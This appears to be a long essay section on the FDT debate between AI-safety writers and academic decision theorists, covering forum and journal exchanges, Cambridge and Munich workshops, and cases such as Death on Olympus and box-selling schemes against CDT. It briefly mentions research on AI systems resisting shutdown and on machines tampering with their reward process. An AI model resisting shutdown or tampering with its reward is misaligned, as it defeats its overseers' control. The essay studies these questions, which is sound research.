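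The philosopher Adam Bales reached a related conclusion in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2023). He examines the argument that advanced AI will avoid exploitation and should therefore be modeled as maximizing expected utility. He concludes that the argument fails as it stands, but in an instructive way. Thornley, who had seen a draft, said Bales's view of money pumps differed somewhat from his own. Thornley later proposed incomplete preferences as a way to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown.

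Wentworth (2024) answers the charge that no coherence theorems exist by presenting one in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. The theorem applies to a small world in which the current state and the agent's action determine the next state, and the agent cares only about the state at some final time. Because these restrictions specify in advance what the agent's preferences are about, the theorem doesn't conflict with Thornley's argument, which allows for conclusions about an agent once we specify what it cares about.

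The philosopher Johan Gustafsson tried to close the gap in his 2022 book of money-pump arguments. He constructs a case in which incomplete preferences force an agent into a loss, using the premise that what is rational at any point in a series of choices depends only on what the agent can still reach. Thornley's policy violates this premise, since the woman with the album refuses the egg because of something she can no longer have.

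AI-safety decision theorists cannot easily side with Gustafsson, because FDT and updateless decision theory (UDT) violate the same premise. A blackmail victim who refuses to pay after the letter has arrived is acting on the value of possibilities no longer open to her. Yudkowsky's argument about the switch has a similar weakness. The woman loses both pennies only because she reconsiders after the coin toss. If she had kept to the policy that looked best beforehand, as UDT recommends, she would have left the switch where it was, and her one penny would have bought the gamble she preferred. UDT tells agents to maximize expected utility when they choose a policy, but this money pump gives them no reason to do so.

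## Forum posts, journal papers and the weight of expert opinion

The dispute over coherence theorems took place mostly online. Yudkowsky and Thornley published their essays without peer review, and readers argued about them in the comments, while Bales made a related argument in a peer-reviewed journal. The debate about functional decision theory (FDT) is split between online posts and journals in much the same way. Where people publish affects which mistakes they correct and how much an outsider should care that hardly any specialist accepts FDT.

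### What referees and forum readers check

When a philosopher submits a paper to a journal, the editors send it to specialist referees, usually anonymous, who recommend accepting it, rejecting it or asking for changes. According to Schwarz, a paper deserves publication if it makes a significant point, is clear, is correctly placed in the existing literature and supports its main claims with coherent arguments. The referee need not agree with it, and Schwarz says he is rarely convinced by the arguments in published papers. He adds that highly ranked journals accept fewer than 5 percent of submissions, so a rejection is weak evidence that a paper is bad.

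Forum writers can immediately publish whatever they like. MacAskill opens *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* by apologizing that it is "sloppier" than he would want a philosophy paper to be and lacks references, but he thought it better to post it than to delay any longer. Demski had already commented on a draft, and he and others answered at length under the published version. Replies can also come quickly. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* (2023), by Bentham's Bulldog, was the fifth post in an exchange about FDT with another blogger, Heighn.

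MacAskill's mistake about the avocado sandwich shows what journals and forums each do well. A journal referee who noticed it could have made him fix it before publication. On the forum, the example stayed in the post and the correction appeared in the comments. Readers see the correction only if they read the comments, but there they can also follow the argument about the mistake, which a journal would have kept private.

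Speed is a weaker reason to avoid journals in decision theory than in machine learning. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that even senior machine learning researchers have largely abandoned established journals for preprint servers, because publishers are slow and a competitor may publish first. Decision theorists face less of this pressure because their debates can run for decades, as the one over Newcomb's problem has since 1969.

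### The referee report

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT paper for an unnamed philosophy journal after they had already revised it once. He recommended major revisions and resubmission, but the editors rejected it because it still had serious problems. He thought it made a significant point but fell short of his other three standards for publication. Among other things, he objected to its account of causal decision theory and the gaps in its formal theory.

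He does not usually publish his referee reports, but he made an exception in 2018 because Yudkowsky and Soares are well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why philosophers have paid their theory so little attention. He denied that the editors had turned them away for being outsiders or breaking obscure academic rules. The main reason, he said, was that the presentation was much less clear and accurate than it could have been, and he thought a few more rounds of major revisions would probably have made the paper publishable. This is one referee's account of the editors' decision, but his detailed list of faults makes it believable.

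A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum with a doctorate in philosophy thought the verdict was to the authors' credit. The commenter had never heard of anyone outside academia publishing in a good philosophy journal without an academic coauthor, and considered it exceptional that people with no formal training had written something Schwarz thought worth revising. Soares had an academic coauthor for the companion paper, "Cheating Death in Damascus". *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the discipline's leading journals, published it in 2020, which shows that philosophy journals are willing to publish a defense of FDT.

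Schwarz also complained that the paper did not mention the similar theories of Fisher and Gauthier. Cases like blackmail and the twin prisoner's dilemma had motivated both theories, and he wanted to know how FDT was related to them. The 2017 version by Yudkowsky and Soares names six forerunners in a single sentence (Spohn, Meacham, Yudkowsky, Dai, Drescher and Gauthier). They then describe their own contribution as a single simple rule, without comparing it to any of them. Their references include Dai's LessWrong post but neither Fisher's theory nor Gauthier's 1986 book, *Morals by Agreement*.

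The only work by Gauthier that the FDT paper cites is his 1994 article, in which he gave up part of an earlier view that was closer to FDT. The paper does not mention the earlier view or Parfit's attack on it. These omissions matter because Parfit's objections apply to FDT with little change.

In his 2019 exchange with Garfinkel, Bensinger agreed that the paper places itself poorly in the literature. He explained that its authors were AI researchers who knew the philosophical literature less well. He also thought MIRI was not very good at talking with philosophers and had too many other priorities to put in the effort he would have liked.

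### LessWrong's case against deferring to philosophers

Poor fit, as well as lack of time, was a reason for neglecting the literature. In 2011 Yudkowsky described working out his own views in ethics when his AI research needed them, then searching online for the nearest academic equivalent. He found the philosophers' versions never quite right for his purposes, and said that reinventing an idea sometimes takes less work than finding and adapting an existing one.

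He was replying to Luke Muehlhauser, who later became director of the institute now called MIRI. In *Less Wrong Rationality and Mainstream Philosophy* (2011), Muehlhauser argued that most of LessWrong's philosophical positions had been standard for half a century among followers of W. V. Quine, who held that philosophy is continuous with science. He concluded that LessWrong's readers need not dismiss philosophy. Eight days later, he made the case against philosophy in *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline* (2011). Readers' votes on LessWrong later stood at 170 points for the first post and 145 for the second.

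In the second post, Muehlhauser says that analytic philosophers rely on intuitions without understanding how the brain produces them. In his view, they spend too long reinterpreting dead authors, and their training keeps them close to traditional ideas when it would be better to start again. He also says that few of them know much about AI, which he thinks forces people to think clearly because nobody can write a confused concept in a programming language. He thinks journals favor established topics, so a philosopher can more easily publish on a stock puzzle about knowledge than on how a superintelligent machine could keep its goals while rewriting itself. He therefore advises people who want to solve new problems to study mathematics and science, and to ask someone who knows philosophy which works are worth reading.

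Muehlhauser added some test scores in *Philosophy Needs to Trust Your Rationality Even Though It Shouldn't*. The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of three questions with tempting wrong answers. The average scores were:

| Group | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|
| People with graduate training in philosophy | 1.32 |
| People at a July 4th fireworks display | 1.53 |
| MIT students | 2.18 |
| People at a LessWrong meetup | 2.69 |

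He also cited studies that found philosophers as prone as laypeople to particular biases. In *A reply to Mark Linsenmayer about philosophy* (2013), he still held that almost all philosophy is useless for figuring out what is true.

This evidence has little bearing on decision theory. The scores are for people with philosophical training in general, while specialists in decision theory are a small group who do a lot of mathematics. Some people at the meetup may also have seen such questions before. Muehlhauser's complaint about intuitions applies to both sides of the dispute over FDT, and in his first post he counts formal work on the foundations of decision theory in philosophy's favor.

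Other people questioned whether LessWrong's writers knew enough philosophy to dismiss it. One commenter asked Yudkowsky which academic discussions he had studied and what was wrong with them. Another, on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that philosophers have known Quine's approach for decades and the logical positivists' approach for about a century, and have raised objections to both, so ignorance of these ideas cannot explain why they are unpersuaded. The commenter suspected that LessWrong's approach looks most convincing to people without expertise. Someone replied that LessWrong's approach only loosely resembles those of Quine and the positivists, and that it would be more relevant to ask why technically minded philosophers who think in terms of probability and software had not reached the same conclusions.

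A professional philosopher who posted on LessWrong as "djc", and whom other users identified as David Chalmers, saw advantages in the separation. He said that people who work in relative isolation make mistakes and reinvent things but also have new ideas, and that engaging with others too early can reduce all three. FDT fits this description well, since Yudkowsky and Soares misdescribed causal decision theory and reinvented part of Gauthier's theory, but also contributed a new account of predictors as systems that compute the agent's own decision function.

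Isolation is less useful once people have developed their ideas and want others to assess them. Muehlhauser regretted that Yudkowsky's work was spread over hundreds of blog posts and long articles with their own vocabulary. He recommended short papers that use a field's standard terms and cite its literature, and warned that anyone who finds little relevant work has almost certainly not looked hard enough. Seven years later, Schwarz recommended much the same in a report.

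### The argument from expert rejection

In June 2026, Bentham's Bulldog ended his case against FDT with an argument for people who cannot judge the technical questions themselves. It has three premises:

1. Nearly all academic decision theorists who know FDT reject it.
2. They have considered it at length and explained their reasons.
3. Outsiders should doubt a view that nearly all the relevant experts reject after considering it at length.

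Bentham's Bulldog supports the second premise with a rule of thumb from the blogger Scott Alexander. According to this rule, mainstream experts are usually wrong when they refuse to engage with a critique and only call it "problematic", but usually right when they declare it incorrect and write papers explaining why. Bentham's Bulldog thinks philosophers have responded to FDT more in the second way. He adds that many laypeople and beginning students like something close to FDT, so its supporters need to explain why the people who know most about the subject do not.

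The first two premises are harder to establish than he suggests. The PhilPapers surveys asked about Newcomb's problem, not about FDT. In another exchange, a LessWrong user asked Bentham's Bulldog which decision theorists he had in mind, and he named Schwarz, MacAskill and a friend who was working on a doctorate. The user objected that only one of these was an established specialist. MacAskill says that he is "not much of a decision theorist". The two critiques that Bentham's Bulldog recommends to his readers are MacAskill's and Schwarz's, but both are online posts and not quite the papers that Alexander's rule requires.

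In 2011 djc reported that he had sent Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory, the forerunner of FDT, to five leading decision theorists, and that those who replied had clearly not grasped the main idea. He blamed the paper, because he thought such readers would have understood a clear enough one. The FDT paper is a later and better introduction, but the episode shows that experts can fail to endorse a theory without having considered it properly.

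Levinstein, Soares's coauthor, is better evidence for Bentham's Bulldog, because he knows the theory well and still does not accept it.

Bentham's Bulldog also says that philosophers have long known of ideas similar to FDT, and have mostly rejected them because they do not survive scrutiny. Counting the philosophers who considered those ideas would greatly increase the number of experts, but make them less unanimous, because Gauthier, Fisher and Meacham all defended related theories. In 2012 Wolfgang Spohn published a paper in *Synthese* with the subtitle "Why Causal Decision Theorists Should One-Box". Nearly every expert rejects FDT exactly as Yudkowsky and Soares state it, but few have studied it closely. Many have studied the more general idea that rational agents act on the policy that serves them best, and a respectable minority agrees with it.

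Supporters of FDT can also say that the experts were answering a different question. Bentham's Bulldog allows that something like FDT may be right about which dispositions are good to have. The experts' rejection of FDT therefore gives an engineer little reason to avoid building a machine that one-boxes. But it is relevant to FDT as a criterion of rightness, which is how Yudkowsky and Soares present it.

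Another reply is that the experts are a biased sample. A commenter on LessWrong argued that Bentham's Bulldog counts only people who publish in academic journals, although many of the most accomplished philosophers now work partly at AI companies and research organizations. The commenter said that a significant share of these philosophers accept some version of FDT, but gave no names or figures. Companies may select for certain views too. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that industry funding can skew the literature even when the funded philosopher is sincere, because a company funds that person rather than someone who disagrees.

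Academic philosophy may select for two-boxers, since students start out evenly divided and specialists are not. But Bentham's Bulldog gives a good reason to doubt that specialists have simply overlooked FDT: they have a strong incentive to produce original work. A LessWrong user doubted that this incentive was strong enough in so small a field. The user compared decision theory with ordinal analysis, a branch of mathematical logic with few experts, where an amateur building on other amateurs' work had recently produced a significant result, if the proof was correct. Amateurs can be ahead of a small field, but the specialists in ordinal analysis have a proof to check, while Yudkowsky and Soares have not yet said how to work out what would follow if a function's output were different.

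The third premise is reasonable for someone who knows only that the experts disagree with FDT. Such a person should doubt that FDT is the correct account of rational choice, though with less confidence than "nearly all experts" suggests, because so few of them have published an assessment of it. People who can follow the arguments should rely less on how many experts disagree, since they can judge Schwarz's objections and the replies directly. Other philosophers' agreement with Schwarz about blackmail adds little for readers who already think he is right, but it gives those who think he is wrong a reason to check whether they have missed something.

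## Workshops, conferences and online exchanges

Few academic decision theorists have published an assessment of FDT. But some had a chance to hear the ideas behind it in May 2015, two years before the FDT paper appeared, when its co-author Nate Soares spoke at a conference in Cambridge that also had Joyce and Hájek on its program. At later workshops, philosophers and AI researchers discussed AI more broadly, while the argument about FDT went on mostly in comment sections.

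### Cambridge, 2015

Cambridge philosophers Huw Price and Arif Ahmed were the lead organizers of the 2015 conference. They worked with MIRI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge institute that studies threats to humanity's survival. According to the announcement, *Self-Prediction in Decision Theory and AI*, MIRI provided the main funding, and two philosophical charities added bursaries for graduate students.

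CSER's *Self-prediction in Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence (Workshop)* describes the subject as agents "whose confidence in the upshot of their current deliberation" affects how they deliberate. Philosophers were already arguing about whether people can predict their own choices while making them, and MIRI's researchers were studying programs that choose badly because of what they can prove about themselves.

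MIRI (2014) announced the conference and later listed twenty confirmed speakers. Five of them came from AI-safety decision theory. Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Patrick LaVictoire were at MIRI. Stuart Armstrong worked at Oxford and was a MIRI research associate. Vladimir Slepnev, who had proved that two FairBots cooperate, worked at Google.

Soares and Slepnev spoke about counterfactuals, and LaVictoire about programs that use proofs to reason about one another. Armstrong spoke about how to choose when one cannot tell which of several observers one is. Fallenstein spoke about "Vingean reflection", the problem of how an agent can trust a successor too clever for it to predict. MIRI (2015) said that these talks and a public lecture by the computer scientist Stuart Russell dealt directly with its research agenda.

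The conference did not prevent later misunderstandings. Joyce and Soares were both on the program, but the FDT paper still claimed that Joyce's representation theorem covers FDT, a claim Schwarz disputes. Joyce and Soares may never have discussed whether it does.

### The workshop series

In 2017 Price started a series called "Decision Theory and the Future of Artificial Intelligence" with Yang Liu, also at Cambridge, and Stephan Hartmann of LMU Munich. CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, both at Cambridge, ran it with the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy. The organizers wanted to apply decision theory to the beneficial development of AI. The series' website, DECISION-AI, lists "community building and road-mapping" as the aims of the first meeting.

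The programs show how rarely AI-safety decision theorists spoke:

| Meeting | Speakers | AI-safety decision theory | Philosophy | Computer science and other fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, May 2015 (earlier conference) | 20 | 5 | 13 | 2 |
| Cambridge, July 2017 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Munich, July 2018 | 11 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Canberra, August 2019 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

Some speakers work in more than one field, so the last two columns are approximate. The two AI-safety decision theorists in the series were Ramana Kumar, who presented his and Kokotajlo's case for studying which procedures to install, and Johannes Treutlein, then at TU Berlin. None of the five from 2015 returned, but several of the academics did. Joseph Halpern, Reuben Stern and Joyce gave talks, and Hájek helped to organize the Canberra meeting.

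The organizers do not seem to have excluded anyone from the Munich meeting. According to PhilEvents' *2nd Workshop on Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, they invited anyone to submit an anonymous abstract. But their interests were much wider than the dispute over FDT. They wanted links with quantum information theory, social network analysis and causal inference, and the program announced by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence includes talks on fairness in machine learning and on moral judgment. Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind spoke about aligning the goals of machines that learn from rewards, a topic in AI safety that does not involve a rival to causal decision theory.

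A few talks came closer to the dispute. In 2017 Briggs argued that the theories rarely disagree in real cases, and the psychologist Ulrike Hahn examined reasons to think that decision theory has little relevance to the future of AI. Frederick Eberhardt, a philosopher at Caltech, discussed which variables can appear together in a causal model. Two quantities that are functions of each other can cause trouble in a causal model, though not in a purely statistical one. This matters for FDT, whose diagrams have to combine causal links with mathematical ones, though Eberhardt's abstract does not mention the theory.

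On the second morning in Munich, Wolfgang Spohn, who has argued that causal decision theorists should take one box, spoke about equilibria in games. Treutlein then spoke about how the decision theory of Newcomblike problems differs between humans and machines. This was the only session in the series that paired an academic defender of one-boxing with an AI-safety decision theorist.

The title of CSER's *Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence III (Invite only)* marks the Canberra meeting as invitation-only. The organizers planned a fourth workshop at Peking University for August 2020 but had to cancel it because of Covid, and it is the last one on DECISION-AI's list. Hartmann and the Cambridge philosopher Jacob Stegenga used the same name for a project they ran from 2020 to 2024. LMU Munich's *Decision Theory and the Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes plans for joint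 research, publications and conferences.

### The special issue

The series also led to a seven-paper special issue of the philosophy journal *Synthese*. Its editors, Liu, Hartmann and Price (2021), write in *Editorial to "Decision theory and the future of AI"* that several papers began as workshop talks and others were submitted in response to an open call. Stern's paper on whether causes must precede their effects clearly grew out of his 2017 talk. So did one by Jiji Zhang, Teddy Seidenfeld and Hailin Liu on the probabilities in causal diagrams. Everitt and Kumar, who had spoken at different meetings, wrote with Marcus Hutter and Victoria Krakovna about when a machine has reason to tamper with the process that rewards it.

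The paper closest to AI-safety decision theory is by Caspar Oesterheld, who does not appear on any of the workshop programs. According to the abstract in DECISION-AI's *Decision Theory and the Future of AI* (2021), he considers an agent that tries to get the highest possible score from an overseer. If the overseer bases the score on expected utility, the agent uses a decision theory to pursue the score, and the overseer also uses one to calculate it. Oesterheld works out when each theory describes the agent's behavior.

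Newcomb's problem shows that an engineer cannot tell how a machine scored by an overseer will choose just by knowing which decision theory it follows. Suppose the overseer never looks in the opaque box and scores each act as evidential decision theory would, giving 990,000 points for taking one box and 11,000 for taking two. Even an agent that follows causal decision theory will take one box, because doing so causes the higher score. But if the overseer counts the money afterwards and awards a point per dollar, the same agent will take both boxes, since this adds 1,000 points whatever the opaque box contains.

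Kenny Easwaran, who spoke at the 2015 conference, classifies Newcomb problems by their payoffs and by the causal structure that makes the act a sign of the state of the world. He classifies decision theories by where they place the hypothetical intervention, which is useful for comparing CDT with FDT because they place it at different points. Marco Zaffalon and Enrique Miranda developed a general theory of rational choice that allows incomplete preferences, two years before Thornley used such preferences to argue against AI-safety writers' claims about coherence.

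None of the seven abstracts mentions FDT or UDT. The special issue shows that philosophers and AI researchers can publish on decision theory in the same venue, but few of them used it to assess MIRI's theories.

A July 2025 meeting of philosophers in Munich also concerned a problem that both communities face. Its questions included whether rational choice requires the ability to do otherwise, and whether suppositions about other choices make sense in a deterministic world. The twelve speakers listed in PhilEvents' *Free Will and Decision Theory '25* include Stern, Solomon and Williamson, but none of the AI-safety researchers from the earlier programs.

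### MacAskill's post

MacAskill's 2019 critique of FDT began when Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, suggested that they try to understand the disagreement without spending much time on it. MacAskill warned readers that he would probably be unable to answer comments, so his exchange with Demski took place largely before publication.

MacAskill twice credits Demski's comments on the draft in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. In one place, he considers Demski's suggestion that FDT's supporters could accept two-boxing when the predictor knows only the agent's nationality. In the other, he reports Demski's view that FDT should do well according to the prior, and replies with the example of the avocado sandwich. MacAskill therefore seems to have added this mistaken example while revising the post in response to criticism, and the post still includes it.

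Demski changed his position on one point, withdrawing his argument from "physics is math". About forty later posts and comments link to the post, including five comments from the November 2019 thread in which Garfinkel and Bensinger debated criteria and procedures. During that debate, Garfinkel became a little less sure that the rival criteria would recommend the same machines.

### The comments under Schwarz's post

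Schwarz answered most of the people who commented on his post between January 2019 and November 2022. The discussion spread slowly between sites. Many LessWrong users admired dxu's reply in a January 2019 thread, but Schwarz's readers did not point it out to him until May 2020. Schwarz thought dxu had misunderstood him. He later told James, the reader who compared thought experiments to unit tests, that another reason for FDT's poor reception among academic philosophers was "the hubris with which it is usually defended".

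The comments affected the post. When James raised his objection about small demands, he quoted Schwarz as assuming only that the blackmailer was "not infallible". The post now calls the blackmailer "extremely reliable", so Schwarz seems to have reworded it. He also added a note directing readers to a case from the comments in which followers of CDT do better than followers of FDT.

This is probably a dog-walking case that a commenter called D proposed and Schwarz restated. On Monday Alice pays Fred $20 for walking her dog, and on Friday she asks for $9 back. She convinces him that before paying, she worked out that FDT would recommend returning the $9, which amused her so much that she gave him $20 instead of $10. If Fred follows FDT, he returns the $9, because he ends up with $11 if FDT recommends returning it and $10 if it doesn't. A follower of CDT keeps all $20. The case has the structure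 of the transparent Newcomb problem, but lacks the large payoff that makes leaving some money behind look wise.

D's other case caused more trouble for Schwarz's own side. An aircraft has three identical autopilots, and a circuit carries out the majority's command. Each autopilot can be almost sure that the other two will agree, in which case its own command has no effect and CDT gives it no reason to prefer the command that keeps the plane on course. Its command makes a difference only if something has gone wrong with the others, and in that case the plane should land at the nearest airport. An autopilot that follows CDT would therefore try to divert a plane that was working perfectly.

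Schwarz first suggested that the system was badly designed. He then replaced the autopilots with three human pilots who vote, and found that CDT still seemed to recommend voting to divert, while EDT gave the intuitive advice to continue. He called this "at first glance, perplexing" and said it seemed to be a Newcomb-type problem that would be relatively easy to set up. This was a concession, because his post had dismissed Newcomb's problem as something that practically never happens. He remained a causal decision theorist, but he was not sure that every AI system should follow CDT.

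D thought that an FDT agent would do even worse and crash the plane, because it would suppose that the autopilots had also given different commands in the past, contrary to what the instruments show. Schwarz came to see the worry but wanted a simpler case to confirm it. The worry seems weaker than D believed. The autopilots gave their earlier commands in response to earlier readings, so supposing a different response to the present reading need not change those commands.

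### June and July 2026

Bentham's Bulldog published his case against FDT on June 29, 2026. It has −13 points on LessWrong and 7 on the Effective Altruism Forum. On LessWrong, a July 3 reply received 36 points, and Schmied's July 8 proposal to rename the subject received 61. These votes reflect the audience more than the arguments. An attack on Yudkowsky posted to both sites in 2023 has −17 points on LessWrong and 46 on the Effective Altruism Forum.

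The reply of July 3 conceded that FDT as it stands relies on impossible suppositions and on an undefined idea of when two algorithms are the same. It proposed instead an agent that follows CDT unless it can find, check and profit from a match between its own decision process and something else in the world. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* defended FDT's verdicts, but its writer did not know enough about logical counterfactuals to answer the charge that the theory is ill-defined. Bentham's Bulldog considers that charge far more serious than FDT's odd verdicts and complained that people neglect it. Comment sections lack a journal's referees, who can insist on a reply to the most serious objection, so everyone can choose which objection to answer.

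Bentham's Bulldog kept his view of FDT, but he did correct his count of its academic supporters after Levinstein commented on the post.

### Papers and corrections

The workshops led to papers, while the online exchanges led mainly to corrections, concessions and new cases. The best-known collaboration between the communities, the paper by Levinstein and Soares, has no clear connection to either. Levinstein is not on the program of any of the four meetings, and the paper was circulating before MacAskill's post.

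The comparison is somewhat unfair to the workshops, because a concession made in an online comment stays public for years, while a philosopher who changes her mind over lunch leaves no record. People can avoid this loss by publishing their conversations. For example, Joe Carlsmith and Nick Beckstead, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, discussed decision theory with Demski and Garrabrant, and another participant posted the conversation as *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*.

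## Problems and results taken up by both fields

People in both communities have done sustained work on a few of the same problems. Four of these are a new version of Death in Damascus, a scheme for taking money from causal decision theorists, the task of building machines that people can switch off, and a set of test questions for language models. It helped that somebody stated each problem exactly, in a form both sides could accept, such as a table of payoffs or a list of conditions on preferences, and that most of the papers have an author who knows both literatures.

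### Death on Olympus

Levinstein and Soares presented "Cheating Death in Damascus" to philosophers at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle in May 2017, three years before *The Journal of Philosophy* published it. Their main counterexample to CDT gives the man in Damascus a third option. He can stay where he is or go to Aleppo for free, or he can pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Death has predicted where he will be and is waiting there. Escaping Death is worth $1,000 to him. If he dies on Olympus he gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501. After subtracting the cost of the climb, his payoffs are:

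| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Climbing has the lowest payoff in every column, so every standard version of CDT forbids it. But Death predicts perfectly, so people who choose either city get nothing, while people who climb get $500. Levinstein and Soares first used a case where the man can buy a random coin for $1. Under CDT, the better of the two cities is worth at least $500 and the coin is worth $499, so he doesn't buy it and dies. They allow that some version of CDT might recommend the coin, but this defense isn't available in the Olympus case.

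Olympus is a harder case for CDT than Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, Lewis could say that two-boxers never had a million to take. In Olympus, as in Spencer's Frustrating Boxes, everyone has $1,000 available wherever Death has gone, so a causal decision theorist cannot attribute the result to worse opportunities. She can still say, correctly, that a climber who finds Death on the summit would have been $500 better off in either city, but anyone who acts on that reasoning dies with nothing.

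"Cheating Death in Damascus" argues for FDT differently from Yudkowsky and Soares's 2017 paper. Levinstein and Soares think intuitions about Newcomb's problem are too divided to settle anything, so they rely on cases whose answers they find clearer: XOR blackmail against EDT, and the coin and Olympus cases against CDT. They sum up FDT as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action," and they state it in terms philosophers already use, adapting Lewis's dependency hypotheses to describe how the world depends on the output of the agent's algorithm rather than on her act.

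The paper leaves out the transparent Newcomb problem, the hitchhiker and blackmail by a predictor, where FDT disagrees with both academic theories. A footnote says that the favored version of FDT differs from CDT in a few more important ways, which "need not concern us here". A philosopher who read only this paper would therefore not see the verdicts that MacAskill and Schwarz find hardest to accept. In each case the paper uses against one academic theory, the other recommends the same action as FDT. MIRI was therefore wrong to announce that FDT "outperforms all earlier theories" in every case the paper considers, since followers of EDT also climb Olympus and followers of CDT also ignore the termite letter. The paper itself claims that neither older theory gets all the cases right.

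Levinstein and Soares say more clearly than the 2017 paper that FDT tells an agent which acts to perform, not which algorithm to have. This makes FDT a rival to CDT as a criterion of rightness, so using CDT to evaluate acts and FDT to evaluate machines would not reconcile them.

The most awkward case for functional decision theory (FDT) in the paper is Murder Lesion, which Joyce had discussed in 2012. A citizen has a gun aimed at a despot. Killing him would be worth 10 to the country, shooting and missing would be worth −30, and not shooting would be worth 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes them bolder but also makes their hands shake. Eight in ten people with the lesion shoot and always miss, while one in ten people without it shoot and always hit. Two-thirds of shooters therefore have the lesion, and shooters leave the country about 17 worse off on average.

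Levinstein and Soares reply that the description is incomplete. FDT's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so a lesion cannot alter it and must influence people in some other way. They suppose that some people automatically shoot or hold fire regardless of what FDT recommends, and that the lesion makes automatic shooting more likely. Among the people who are free to follow the recommendation, one in five still has the lesion, so the expected value of shooting is 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and FDT recommends it. They admit that people who shoot may do worse on average, but attribute this to factors outside FDT's control.

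That sounds like a two-boxer's excuse for being poor, but it is a better excuse here because nobody's lesion depends on which theory she follows. If everyone followed a theory that recommended not shooting, there would be just as many lesions and automatic shooters, and the country would miss out on the average gain of 2 from each person who was free to choose.

A more serious problem is how to tell when a prediction depends on the agent's algorithm. Levinstein and Soares say that Death could look up the man's location in an appointment book without simulating anybody, and that if the book is reliable, its entries depend on the man's decision procedure. But they also imagine a predictor who looks only at eye color, in a world where 99 percent of blue-eyed people take two boxes. They see no dependence in that case, and FDT recommends two-boxing. Both methods are reliable, so reliability cannot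 explain the difference, and Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that they have no general theory of when a prediction depends on an algorithm.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks FDT therefore gives no answer even in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent. He considers an obvious fix, in which the agent asks what she would expect if she learned her algorithm's output. This turns FDT into an updateless form of EDT. If a gene made people take two boxes and the predictor tested for it, the agent would take one box to avoid getting evidence that she has the gene. FDT's supporters reject this kind of reasoning in the smoking lesion. Bentham's Bulldog noted in a 2026 correction that Levinstein himself does not accept FDT.

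### Two boxes for a dollar each

Causal decision theorists often say that Newcomb's problem never comes up. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a problem that somebody would have a financial reason to set up. Both are computer scientists, and they published the paper in *The Philosophical Quarterly*.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one of them or neither. Yesterday she predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. Both of them believe that her prediction is right with a probability of 75 percent. The box he buys contains money only if she was wrong, so on average he gains:

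0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

Followers of EDT and FDT therefore buy nothing. A follower of CDT calculates differently. He cannot affect yesterday's prediction, so he asks how likely each box is to be full, whichever one he ends up buying. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy box 1 or box 2, and p₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. Box 1 is full unless she predicted box 1, and box 2 is full unless she predicted box 2, so:

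P(box 1 is full) + P(box 2 is full) = (p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀

The two probabilities add up to at least 1, so one of them must be at least one half. Buying that box has an expected value of at least:

0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

He buys it and loses 25 cents on average. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

In Newcomb's problem, two-boxers still win money, but less than they could have. This buyer could have kept his dollar by declining the offer, and anyone who can predict causal decision theorists can profit by making it to them.

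A defender of CDT could object that the two sides disagree about how to calculate expected gains, so an expected loss proves little. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a step that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer can't bind himself on Monday to refuse on Tuesday, and under CDT he treats his later choice like any other future event. He foresees that he will buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays the 20 cents, even though he would have lost nothing by refusing both offers.

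AI-safety decision theorists had been working on similar schemes. Demski's forum post *Dutch-Booking CDT*, which benefited from correspondence with Oesterheld, argues that someone can exploit a CDT agent whose causal expectations differ from the conditional expectations that EDT uses.

One of several defenses of CDT that Oesterheld and Conitzer consider is that nobody can predict a causal decision theorist well enough, but the seller only needs to do better than chance. If she is right 55 percent of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer will still value one of them at $1.05 or more, and the seller will make an average of 5.5 cents per sale. People are often that predictable. An online rock-paper-scissors program reportedly won 61 percent more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. A seller who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict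 it perfectly.

The buyer would make money by tossing a coin that the seller could not predict. But CDT never requires him to toss it, because it never values a random choice between the boxes above the better box. A seller who sees him take out a coin can also empty both boxes, and then under CDT the buyer should not toss it.

Schwarz handles such problems differently. He assumes that causal decision theorists should accept "ratifiability", which permits an act only if it has the highest expected utility supposing one chooses it. Taking either box fails this test, because a buyer who is sure he will take one box expects the money to be in the other. Walking away fails too, because a buyer who is sure he will walk away expects both boxes to be full. When no act passes, Schwarz says the agent should be undecided, in a stable state where no option looks better than staying undecided.

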